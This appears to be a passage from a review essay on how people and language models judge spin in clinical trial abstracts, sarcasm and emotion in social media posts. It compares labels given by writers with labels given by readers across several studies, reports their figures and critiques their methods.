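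The clinicians rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Those who read spun abstracts gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the real effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large. They also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reprint one of the pairs, from a trial in advanced breast cancer. The treatments did not differ significantly in the primary outcome, the time until the disease progressed (p = 0.43). The original authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparison, with results "slightly favoring treatment A". In the neutral version, the conclusion is that treatment A "was not more effective".

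The rewriters changed which results were reported as well as the tone. They removed the median length of response among patients whose tumours responded, which was 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 with the comparison. They added the share of patients who had died, which was slightly higher with treatment A. Clinicians who read different versions therefore saw different evidence, and some of the 0.71-point difference may be a sensible response to that evidence.

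The neutral conclusion also goes a little too far, which is an easy mistake to make when correcting an author's overstatement. The trial's confidence interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression with treatment A to a 14% higher one, so treatment A may well be better, or it may be somewhat worse. The most accurate conclusion is that the trial did not settle the question.

### Language models that read spun abstracts

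Yun and colleagues gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama and several medical models. They first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

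The researchers then asked the models to rate the treatment's benefit on the clinicians' scale. On average, the models rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the spun version, nearly five times the clinicians' gap. All 22 models had a larger gap than the clinicians, ranging from 1.24 to 6.05. Being able to recognise spin did little to reduce the effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost always spotted spin when asked, still had a gap of 2.50.

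The abstracts make it harder to conclude that models are more gullible than doctors. Another pair comes from a trial that added a new method to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The spun version reports that the new method helped detect more abnormal tissue in women with mildly abnormal test results. The neutral version reports that, across all the women in the trial, the detection rate was 21.8% with the new method and 19.9% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4o Mini gave the spun version 7 out of 10 and the neutral version 3. A model that has only the spun version cannot know the overall result. The clinicians couldn't either, but they may have known from experience that authors who highlight a subgroup often have a disappointing main result.

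A second experiment supports this explanation. Yun and colleagues collected 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. The models' average gap fell to 1.99, which the researchers attribute to using a model as the rewriter. One likely reason is that GPT-4o, unlike the human rewriters, could not add missing results from the full article. If so, much of the original gap came from the information in the abstracts, and 1.99 is closer to the effect of wording alone. No clinicians read these abstracts, so there is no human score for comparison.

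The effect carried over into summaries for the public. The researchers asked all 22 models to explain each cancer abstract so that a ten-year-old could follow it, and had three models rate the treatment's benefit from the explanation alone. Explanations of spun abstracts scored 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model. In one pair, about a treatment for childhood leukaemia, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote from the spun abstract that the treatment helped children's blood counts recover and that girls did better on it than boys. From the neutral abstract, it wrote that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine". In both explanations, it wrote that survival was about the same.

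These summaries may be faithful to the abstracts, which is the usual goal of a summary. But they repeated the authors' emphasis to readers who are less able than clinicians to discount it. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models also exaggerated that emphasis. No member of the public rated the explanations, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

Changing the prompt narrowed the gap on the cancer abstracts, which was originally 3.38. It fell to 1.94 when the researchers told the models which abstracts contained spin and to be more sceptical of those, but only to 2.59 when they gave each model its own earlier judgment on spin instead. It fell the most, to 1.14, when they had the model decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer.

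That is still above the clinicians' 0.71, and some of the improvement may come simply from the models following the prompt, which told them to distrust spun abstracts. With the combined prompt, two small medical models overcorrected and rated treatments lower after reading the spun versions, one by 1.29 points and the other by 0.11. The methods also worked less well on the 150 abstracts from other specialties, where a model's own earlier verdict made no difference. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

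### A model's verdict from the conclusion alone

A model's tendency to accept authors' claims can also help to find spin. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Windisch and colleagues (2026) took 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals, each with two groups of patients and one primary outcome. Two of the researchers labelled each trial positive if it had met its primary outcome and negative if not, which gave 146 positive and 104 negative trials. The team then had three OpenAI models classify each trial in the same way, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and then from progressively more of the abstract.

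The best model, o1, had an F1 score of 0.93 with the conclusion alone and 0.97 with the title and full abstract. Most authors in these journals had therefore written conclusions that gave the right impression. The researchers were interested in the ten exceptions, which the model classified as positive from the conclusion alone but negative from the whole abstract.

In six of the ten, the authors had left the primary outcome out of the conclusion. In one they reported an improvement in a subgroup, and in another they didn't distinguish primary from secondary outcomes. The last two were false alarms. Their authors had stated clearly which treatment did better, but the model assumed it was the new treatment when it was the standard one. For comparison, the researchers looked at ten negative trials that the model had classified correctly, and only one lacked the overall primary result in its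 conclusion.

The method found eight real cases in 104 negative trials (7.7%), far below the 58.3% that Boutron and colleagues found. The samples differ in period, field and journals, but the methods also measure different things. Boutron and colleagues counted any spin that two readers could identify, whereas this method finds only conclusions that mislead a capable model about whether the trial succeeded. It would miss a conclusion that stated the true result and then added an encouraging comment. Only one researcher classified the misleading conclusions, so the count of eight depends on a single person's judgement.

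### Why a reader can correct the authors of a trial

Windisch and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for what counts as spin, but whether a trial met its primary outcome is much clearer. Their two labellers agreed on 243 of the 250 trials, and the other seven disagreements came from simple mistakes that were easy to resolve. A careful reader can therefore overrule the authors without knowing more about the trial than they do, because the authors have published the numbers and their conclusion has to follow from them. Readers have no comparable evidence for checking whether the owner of the dented car felt relieved.

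The check works only if the reader has the right numbers. An abstract may not contain them, as the colposcopy trial shows, and authors can also leave an awkward result out of the full article. Outside records are valuable in such cases. Chiu and colleagues describe a comparison of articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Of 16 trials that the agency had judged questionable or negative, 3 had articles with spin. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that someone other than the authors can apply the standard.

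Authors can reasonably reply that they know which result matters most, because they have treated the patients and followed the field for years. A primary outcome can also turn out to be a poor choice. If a drug failed to delay tumour growth but patients lived two years longer, a summary that reported only the failure would be absurd. The researchers who ran the breast cancer trial may have had good reasons to think that longer responses were important.

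However, the authors already gave their opinion on what mattered most when they chose the primary outcome, before they knew the results. A choice made afterwards is much easier to get wrong. Suppose a treatment does nothing and the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and that outcome will look like the important one.

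A summary can defer to the authors on which secondary finding to mention while still reporting the main result and claiming no more than the data support. For the breast cancer trial, it could state that the trial found no clear difference in time to progression, its main outcome, and that responses lasted longer with treatment A, a finding that deserves further study.

Computer scientists rarely commit to a primary outcome in advance, so the summaries of most papers in SciTLDR can't be checked against one. Whether a method is "novel" or its performance "competitive" also depends on which earlier work it is compared with, and a careful reader needs to know the field about as well as the authors do to object to those words.

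## Sarcasm labelled by the people who wrote it

A reader can check a trial's abstract against its numbers, but has no such numbers for checking whether a remark is sarcastic. Suppose the owner of the dented car had ended the post with "So proud of him." A reader who knows only about the tank and the dent would probably take this as sarcasm, a remark whose intended meaning differs from its literal one, usually to mock or criticise. But the owner, relieved that the brother was driving again, could have meant it sincerely.

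Researchers call sarcasm "intended" if the writer meant the remark sarcastically, and "perceived" if the audience takes it that way. The line about the brother would be perceived but not intended sarcasm, while a sarcastic joke that every reader takes at face value is only intended.

### Three ways of labelling sarcasm

The simplest way to label perceived sarcasm is to ask readers. Riloff and colleagues (2013) collected three readers' answers for each of 3,200 tweets and kept the majority answer. Such answers depend partly on who the readers are. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) describes a study in which Indian linguists relabelled these tweets, which Americans had labelled first. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than people of the same nationality did. Even a reader who shares the writer's background can miss intended sarcasm that depends on something the text leaves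 out.

A second method relies on markers that writers add themselves, such as the hashtag #sarcasm on Twitter or "/s" at the end of a Reddit comment. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used "/s" to find 1.34 million sarcastic comments among 533 million. They kept only comments by people who had already used the marker, since others may not know it, and dropped replies to sarcastic comments, because people often answer sarcasm with unmarked sarcasm. They checked 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments by hand and found that "/s" meant something else in only 1% of the marked ones.

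Two percent of the unmarked comments were clearly sarcastic. 2% of 532 million is more than 10 million comments, about eight times the number of marked ones. The estimate rests on just ten comments, so the true ratio could be quite different, but writers seem to leave most of their sarcasm unmarked.

Writers have most reason to add a marker, such as a sarcasm hashtag, when they expect to be misunderstood without it. Researchers then delete the marker, since it would give away the answer, and ask a person or a model to judge the remaining text. Oprea and Magdy found 831 tweets with sarcasm hashtags in what was left of Riloff and colleagues' collection. Readers who saw these tweets without the hashtags had labelled 58% of them as not sarcastic. This test is somewhat unfair to the readers, because the researchers had removed information that the writers supplied.

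Readers did better on Reddit, where they could see the whole conversation. Khodak and colleagues gave five people 100 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair was sarcastic. Individuals were right 82% of the time and their majority vote 92%, though choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone.

The third method is to ask the writer. It can capture unmarked sarcasm that no reader would notice, but it depends on the writer's memory, honesty and idea of what sarcasm is.

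### How iSarcasm collected writers' labels

For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. Each user explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to convey the same message without sarcasm. The researchers hoped this would stop people from misjudging their old tweets to suit the survey.

The explanations contain private knowledge that makes author labels valuable. In one tweet, the writer thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and mentioned having a flight to catch. The writer wrote only in the explanation that the author had berated them there and accused them of lying about the flight.

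The researchers rejected tweets less than 48 hours old, tweets with fewer than five words and surveys completed in under three minutes. They also excluded verified accounts and those with more than 30,000 followers, in case people submitted a celebrity's tweets as their own. A trained linguist then read each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and discarded any whose explanation was unclear or unjustified.

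These steps cut the sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777, but removed only one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic ones. Rejecting a survey for being completed too quickly would have removed all four of its tweets, so the linguist probably made most of the cuts. The sarcastic labels in iSarcasm are therefore writers' claims that a reader found convincing. The same was true of a later collection, which *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes. Its organisers judged that many of the roughly 2,000 Arabic texts people had written as examples of sarcasm "were not truly sarcastic", and hired native speakers to check them.

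Writers also used the word "sarcasm" broadly. The linguist sorted the 777 tweets into types and classed only 324 as sarcasm in the narrow sense, meaning that they contradicted the facts and criticised someone. Another 245 were irony without an obvious target, and the rest were satire, exaggeration, understatement or rhetorical questions. One writer joked that the worst part of giving up cigarettes was meeting old schoolmates in a vape shop. A reader could understand that joke and still not call it sarcastic.

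### How well readers match the writers

Oprea and Magdy had three readers label each tweet in a test set and took the majority answer.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Writer: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Measured against the writers' labels, the readers' labels have a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.616. Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers should not trust readers to label sarcasm. Readers are certainly a poor source for what writers intended, but they also disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.51 between the writers and the readers' majority, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs of readers. The first figure is higher partly because a majority vote cancels individual slips, but the results still do not show a group of readers who agree with each other and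 differ only from the writers.

The result held up in a larger test. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, collected five readers' labels for each of 1,400 English texts, 200 of them sarcastic. The majority label had an F1 score of 0.613, compared with 0.523 for individual readers. The majority correctly identified 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts but also labelled 164 of the other 1,200 as sarcastic.

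Some of those 164 look like mistakes in the gold labels. In one text, the writer reports losing a follower after mentioning being unwell and adds "Dontcha love Twitter". The gold label is "not sarcastic", but few readers would agree. Survey respondents had to explain their label only when they called a text sarcastic, so mistakes like this one were less likely to be caught.

### How well models match the writers

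Oprea and Magdy tested seven models, including the best available for several earlier datasets. One, MIARN, had an F1 score of 0.874 on tweets that Ptáček and colleagues had labelled by hashtag. On iSarcasm it scored 0.364, which was the highest of the seven. The lowest was 0.286.

The models had learned very little that applied to iSarcasm, where a program that called every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.3. The drop from 0.874 exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of label, because more than half of the tweets in the hashtag collection are sarcastic and the same program would score 0.72 on it. But the rarity of sarcasm in iSarcasm doesn't explain the whole drop, since only about a fifth of the tweets in Riloff and colleagues' collection are sarcastic and the best model scored 0.741 on it.

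By 2022 the best system had reached 0.605 on the texts that Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues used, nearly matching the readers' majority and beating individual readers. Those texts may have been easier, because the organisers had asked people to write something sarcastic on the spot instead of supplying old tweets, and sarcasm written on request is probably obvious.

Comparing datasets also mixes up the source of the labels with the kind of text. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, avoided this by collecting labels from both the writers and other people for the same 7,040 replies. They gave 188 people short descriptions of situations, such as a friend who leaves everything to the last minute and complains that his colleagues procrastinate. The participants typed what they would say, and only afterwards rated how sarcastic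 each reply was, from 1 to 6. Other people then read the same descriptions and rated the replies.

Writers and readers called similar shares of the replies sarcastic, 31% and 34%, but models consistently did better when trained on the readers' labels. One reason is probably that several readers rated each reply and only one writer did, so the readers' labels contain less random error. The other is that a reader and a model work from the same information, whereas the writer may have had something else in mind.

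Recent tests of language models mostly use other kinds of label. The Reddit "/s" marker is the closest of these to a writer's own report. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), GPT-4 classified about 70% of such comments correctly without special training, while a version of Llama 2 trained on the task reached 83%. Both models date from 2023, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

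Even better models will encounter some comments whose text doesn't show whether they are sarcastic. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, includes a task built from the same Reddit comments. Its makers noticed that many of the comments make sense only with the image or article under discussion. They kept only comments of at least 100 characters that came with a reply, which left 679 of the 64,666 in the test set.

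Some models have no trouble detecting sarcasm when the wording reveals it. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), four versions of Google's Gemini and one version of Meta's Llama 4 found all the posts in a set labelled "hard sarcasm", while OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano found 4.6%. These scores measure agreement with the benchmark's reference answers, so they don't show that Gemini can tell what a particular writer privately meant.

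### Whether an author's earlier posts help

A friend who knows that someone is always sarcastic can recognise their sarcasm more easily than a stranger can. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, tried to give models the same advantage by summarising each author's earlier tweets as a list of numbers. Some models received only this summary, not the tweet they had to classify.

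| What the model saw | F1 on hashtag labels | F1 on readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| Earlier tweets only | 0.922 | 0.478 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.714 |

The last two rows use the same method of summarising the earlier tweets. On the hashtag labels, the model did better with the author's history alone than another model did with the tweet itself, but on the readers' labels, the history added almost nothing. Oprea and Magdy treat hashtags as a record of intention and conclude that an author's past reveals what the author intends but not what others perceive. This makes sense because the readers had not studied the author's past, so it could affect their labels only through the tweet.

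To rule out a difference between the two sets of tweets, the researchers relabelled the 701 tweets that readers had judged, counting a tweet as sarcastic if it had a sarcasm hashtag. The history-only score rose from 0.478 to 0.797. But relabelling also raised the share of tweets labelled sarcastic from 27% to 58%. If the scores are for the sarcastic class, the score of a program that called every tweet sarcastic would have risen from 0.43 to 0.73, so most of the improvement may have come from the change in proportions. The test portion also had only 62 tweets.

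The 0.922 on the larger hashtag collection is much stronger evidence, but it may not be evidence about intention. A model that isn't given the tweet can hardly distinguish a person's sarcastic tweets from the sincere ones posted around the same time. It may have learned to recognise the sort of person who uses sarcasm hashtags, which would be nearly useless on iSarcasm because every writer there supplied one sarcastic tweet and three others. These results therefore leave it unclear whether an author's history helps to identify which remarks the author meant sarcastically.

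### Writers overestimate how well readers understand them

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments showing that people tend to believe they communicate by e-mail more effectively than they do. The last two experiments suggest that the cause is egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. People who write something sarcastic "hear" the tone as they read it back, so they tend to overestimate how clear it is to a recipient who has only the words.

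The same overconfidence appears in speech. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly gave speakers ambiguous sentences and told them which meaning to convey. "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, doesn't make clear who had the gun. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, 40 pairs of people worked through 16 such sentences. The speaker read each one aloud, then estimated whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners chose the right meaning 61% of the time.

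The newspaper also reports that speakers were wrong in 46% of the cases where they thought they had been understood. That does not fit the other figures. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay about this research, gives 46% as the share of misunderstood sentences that the speaker thought had got through, and 12% as the share of understood sentences that the speaker thought had failed. These reproduce the total:

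0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 = 0.54 + 0.18 = 0.72

When speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong about a quarter of the time (0.18 / 0.72), even though they knew that every sentence was ambiguous.

Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people, who also knew the intended meanings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. The researchers suggest that speaking takes up attention, and that speakers overrate pauses and stresses that are too slight to help a listener.

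Knowing the intended meaning can also mislead outsiders. The essay describes an earlier experiment by Keysar in which Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the participants who read that the meal had been bad, 59% thought June would detect sarcasm, compared with 3% of those who read that it had been good. June received the same words in both cases and did not know how the meal had gone. Some participants may have imagined a sarcastic tone of voice, which would justify part of the difference. Even so, the overhearers' good estimates may not carry over to sarcasm.

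Familiarity seems to make the problem worse. In experiments by Carter, Epley and colleagues, reported in *closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers*, people overestimated how well they had conveyed the meaning of ambiguous phrases, and did so more when the listener was a friend or spouse than when it was a stranger. Someone who tweets mainly for friends may be especially likely to leave out what a stranger would need to understand the tweet.

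Readers may also be too sure of themselves. The Language Log blog post *Illusions of understanding* quotes a study in which Chinese listeners thought they had identified a speaker's meaning 85% of the time, 41 percentage points more often than they had. The speakers overestimated the listeners' success by 26 points. A reader who is certain that a tweet is sincere may therefore be no more reliable than one who hesitates.

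None of these experiments gives reason to doubt writers' reports of what they meant. In Keysar and Henly's study, the experimenters had assigned the meanings, so the speakers could hardly be wrong about them, but they misjudged what the listeners understood. An author label can therefore be an excellent record of intended sarcasm without reliably predicting whether other people will perceive it.

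### Readers who missed it and writers who did not show it

The readers in the iSarcasm test missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets. One explanation is that these tweets were sarcastic and the readers failed to detect it. They were strangers labelling isolated tweets, whereas a writer's followers may have known the writer's opinions and seen the tweet in its thread.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a second task in the study by Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues. Readers saw a sarcastic text beside its writer's non-sarcastic version and had to pick the sarcastic one. The majority was right 97% of the time, and individual readers were right 82% of the time. This suggests that nearly all the texts contained some sign of sarcasm in their wording, and that many individual errors were slips that most other readers did not make. But the task also told readers that one of the two texts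 was sarcastic, and people reading Twitter don't have that information.

The other explanation is that the writers failed to express the sarcasm, as the research on overconfidence would predict. Most of the readers and the best system all missed the sarcasm in a text that calls Biden "a great President like none other we have had". A supporter could post those words sincerely, so a reader who took them literally made no mistake. The thanks to the author at the book signing could also pass as sincere, unless the writer's followers had already heard about the quarrel.

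Both explanations are probably true of some texts. Showing each tweet to the writer's own followers in its original thread would help separate the two explanations, because if the followers missed the sarcasm too, it would be hard to blame the readers.

Missed sarcasm is also the smaller part of the disagreement. In the larger test, the majority missed 39 sarcastic texts but saw sarcasm in 164 that were labelled as sincere. Writers' overconfidence cannot explain those 164. Some are probably labelling errors, and others may arise because people find more sarcasm when asked to look for it.

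### Which label suits which use

A program that replies to the writer has to respond to what the writer meant. If a customer sincerely thanks a company for "amazing service" and the company's chatbot apologises for the bad experience, the reply is wrong even if most strangers would also have suspected sarcasm. A company that counts its satisfied customers also needs to know what they meant. Writers' labels are the right standard for both uses, although a program that has only the message will sometimes do better to ask the writer than to guess.

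Forecasting how an audience will react requires labels from readers, preferably people like those in the audience. The majority answer is often not enough. An advertiser, for example, would want to know if 40% of readers were going to take a joke literally. In a 2025 competition, researchers had models predict the distribution of readers' ratings for the replies in Jang and Frassinelli's collection. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) includes a prompt instructing the model to give the probability of each rating from 1 to 6.

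Oprea and Magdy suggest using intended sarcasm to study people's opinions and perceived sarcasm to detect hate speech. The second suggestion works if the aim is to protect readers from posts they will take as attacks. A moderator deciding whether to ban the writer would reasonably also want to know what the writer intended.

A tool that warns people before they post a joke that will fall flat needs both labels for the same text. The writer can tell the tool that the line is sarcastic, but the research on overconfidence suggests that someone else should estimate how many readers will notice.

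## Emotions reported by the people who wrote the posts

Writers who label a remark as sarcastic are reporting an intention, but those who label a post as angry could be reporting a feeling or only describing the wording. The post about the dented car involves at least three emotions: the owner's relief, the annoyance in the text, and whatever a reader feels, such as amusement or indignation on the owner's behalf.

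Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019), in *GoodNewsEveryone*, illustrate the difference with the headline "Djokovic happy to carry on cruising". The word "happy" attributes joy to the tennis player. A supporter of his rival Roger Federer may be disappointed to read the headline, and the journalist who wrote it may have felt nothing.

Most emotion datasets record none of these three directly, only readers' guesses about what the writer felt or expressed. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) argues that researchers mainly want to know the writer's emotional state and use the text as a convenient proxy for it. That is true of someone who tracks public mood through social media. But a chatbot designer also needs to know how users will feel when they read the chatbot's replies, as Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out in *WRIME*.

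### One set of sentences and two questions

In *EMOBANK*, first presented in 2017, Buechel and Hahn (2022) tested how much the choice of question affects emotion ratings. Online workers rated 10,062 English sentences from sources such as headlines, blogs, novels, letters and travel guides. They judged how the author felt while writing each sentence and, in a separate task, how people in general would feel when reading it. Five workers answered each question for each sentence, on three scales from 1 to 5: unhappy to happy, calm to excited, and controlled to in control.

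The question about readers drew stronger ratings, further from the neutral midpoint of 3. Workers agreed more on this question by one measure and less by another. Each worker's ratings correlated slightly better with the average (0.634, compared with 0.605 for the writer question), but they also lay further from it (0.386 points, compared with 0.335). Buechel and Hahn attribute the larger distances to the stronger ratings, since people who use more of a scale have more room to differ. When a sentence drew equally strong ratings under both questions, the distances were also equal on average. Buechel and Hahn conclude that the reader question gives better data.

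The workers' instructions weaken that conclusion. Those who judged the author's feelings received a list of hints, including that sentences in the past tense or third person tend to express fairly neutral feelings. Anyone who followed this hint would have given such sentences weaker ratings, whatever the author felt. The workers who judged readers' feelings did not receive it.

No author took part in either EmoBank task. Kajiwara and colleagues note that its "writer" labels are therefore readers' guesses, so the agreement figures measure how similar the guesses were, not whether they were right. But changing only the question did change the ratings, so when other studies ask writers and readers differently worded questions, the wording may explain some of the difference between their answers.

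### Authors and strangers label the same posts

Li and colleagues recruited 123 American social media users, who submitted screenshots of 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six readers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the screenshots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares each group's labels with the authors', first for all 28 categories and then after the researchers merged them into seven broad ones.

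| | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, 7 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Dissimilar readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Readers and models did relatively well on anger, love and sadness. Relief, which the car owner felt, was among the hardest to identify. Merging the categories raised every score, so some errors came from confusing similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. Even then, the scores were low enough to show that readers often chose a quite different emotion.

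Readers who shared the author's background were slightly better at identifying the author's emotions. For the median post, their majority labels had an F1 score of 0.29, while the dissimilar readers' labels scored 0, meaning that they matched none of the author's labels. With seven categories, both groups had a median of 0.67, so the similar readers seem to be better mainly at distinguishing closely related emotions. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

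The models outperformed similar readers only on recall, as their precision was the same. The models selected more emotions and labeled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. Majority voting probably widened the lead, because it discards any emotion that only one reader in three noticed. The models were unanimous on 84% of their decisions and the human readers on 70%, so voting removed fewer of the models' labels.

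One of the posts with a poor match reads "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." Its author labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. A reader could infer excitement from the exclamation mark and the smile, and love is a fair guess about someone with a new pet. Nothing in the post suggests optimism, so a careful reader would leave it out, which would lower their recall.

### How far to trust the authors' labels

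Li and colleagues conclude that third parties cannot reliably infer private states from text, but their form asked what the posts expressed. The dove's owner knows best whether they felt optimistic, but whether the post expresses optimism depends partly on what other people can read in it.

The delay between writing and labelling also matters. Authors could only submit posts that were between 24 hours and a year old. Someone who rereads a months-old post has to reconstruct the feeling, partly from the same words that a stranger sees.

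Research on speech suggests how large this effect could be. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' own ratings with observers' ratings in two collections of recordings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In one collection, speakers rated how positive they felt immediately after a monologue, and agreement with the observers' average was 0.35. In the other, speakers rated short segments after watching their own recordings, and agreement was 0.78. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings explains the difference. Acting may also explain much of it, because the second collection consists of acted conversations and actors display emotion more clearly than most people. If timing has this effect, the people whose posts Li and colleagues studied probably agreed with readers more than they would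 have on the day they posted. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people inside a chatbot, within moments of writing.

Two of the researchers also read every post and flagged 9.2% as having author labels that the content could not reasonably justify. They agreed with each other on 89% of posts, and a senior colleague settled the rest. If each of them flagged about 9% of posts, they would agree on 83% by chance alone, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.34.

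The team kept the flagged labels because no outsider can verify what an author felt. This is a good reason to keep a label that records a feeling, such as the car owner's relief, but not one that records what a post expresses. If the form asks what the post expresses, a label that neither the text nor its context supports is a wrong answer.

People also label posts differently even when they understand them the same way. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, compared readers with other readers and found that some apply many labels and others few, and that they distinguish between related emotions differently. In one of their datasets, three research assistants labelled 1,677 passages of *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one entered an emotion for only 184. An agreement score can count such gaps as disagreement about the novel.

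The same thing could easily happen between an author and a reader. In Li and colleagues' data, authors gave four or more labels to 22% of the posts they considered emotional. Suppose an author ticks five emotions and a reader ticks only the most obvious of the five. The reader's precision is 1 and recall is 0.20, so the F1 score is 0.33, about what the similar readers scored. The low scores therefore show that authors and readers chose different labels, but they are much weaker evidence that readers misunderstood the authors.

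### Labels chosen at the moment of posting

Users of Vent, a social network, tag each message with an emotion when they post it, so they don't have to remember later how they felt. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) started with 33 million of these messages and about 700 tags. They kept 9.75 million short messages with 88 emotions, which Vent groups into nine categories such as sadness and affection. They then trained a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the writer's tag.

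The test with people used 30 messages for each of the 88 emotions, 2,640 in all. Five readers from a pool of 84 labelled each message, trying to match the emotion the writer had chosen.

| Labels treated as correct | Source of the predictions | F1, 88 emotions | F1, 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' | Readers | 0.151 | 0.383 |
| Writers' | Model | 0.181 | 0.395 |
| Readers' | Model | 0.246 | 0.471 |

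The model's predictions matched the writers' tags slightly better than the readers' judgments did. They matched the readers' judgments even better, although the model was trained only on writers' tags. This is probably because individual writers' circumstances average out across millions of messages, so the model learns what emotion a given wording usually signals, and readers rely on that too.

The scoring method weakens both comparisons. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues pooled all five readers' answers instead of taking a majority vote. For the nine categories, the pooled answers had a recall of 0.725 and a precision of 0.261. Because each message has only one tag from its writer, dividing recall by precision gives the average number of different categories the readers named per message, about 2.8. At most one of these could be right. A majority vote might have closed the model's lead of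 0.012. Pooling also made the readers' labels easier for the model to match, because about 2.8 categories per message counted as correct instead of one.

The website gave readers unusual help by telling them after every choice whether they had matched the writer, but they still named the writer's exact emotion only 11% of the time. Random guessing among 88 emotions would succeed about 1% of the time, so the tags carry information, but writers probably chose many of them carelessly. In a trial run, workers complained to the researchers that the tags were ambiguous or meaningless. Labeling a post right away avoids errors of memory, but an app user who wants to post quickly has little reason to choose the label with care.

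### Anger that readers do not see

WRIME allows a direct comparison between how well readers agree with the writer and how well they agree with each other. Kajiwara and colleagues collected 17,000 Japanese social media posts from 50 people, who rated each of their own posts for eight emotions, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Three readers then rated every post. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a difference of three points nine times as heavily as a difference of one. Each kappa below is an average, either over the three pairs of readers or over the three pairings of a reader with the writer.

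| Emotion | Kappa between readers | Kappa between writer and reader | Strong emotions that readers rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.69 | 0.63 | 18.2% |
| Sadness | 0.58 | 0.48 | 33.6% |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.36 | 35.8% |
| Anger | 0.61 | 0.37 | 58.6% |
| Trust | 0.23 | 0.13 | 81.5% |
| All eight | 0.56 | 0.46 | 36.9% |

Here, unlike in the iSarcasm test, readers agreed with one another more than they agreed with the writers. The readers seem to have shared an understanding of the posts that differed from the writers' own. The difference in agreement was small for joy and surprise but striking for anger, where readers agreed well with one another and poorly with the writers. Trust is a poor test because even the readers hardly agreed about it. It also had the lowest agreement in Öhman and colleagues' labels for the Hemingway novel.

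Writers reported at least some anger in 15% of posts, while readers saw it in fewer than 5%. Based on the published counts, when a reader saw anger, the writer had also reported it about three times in four. But readers saw anger in only about 22% of the posts whose writers reported any, so the lack of an anger label from readers is weak evidence that the writer felt none.

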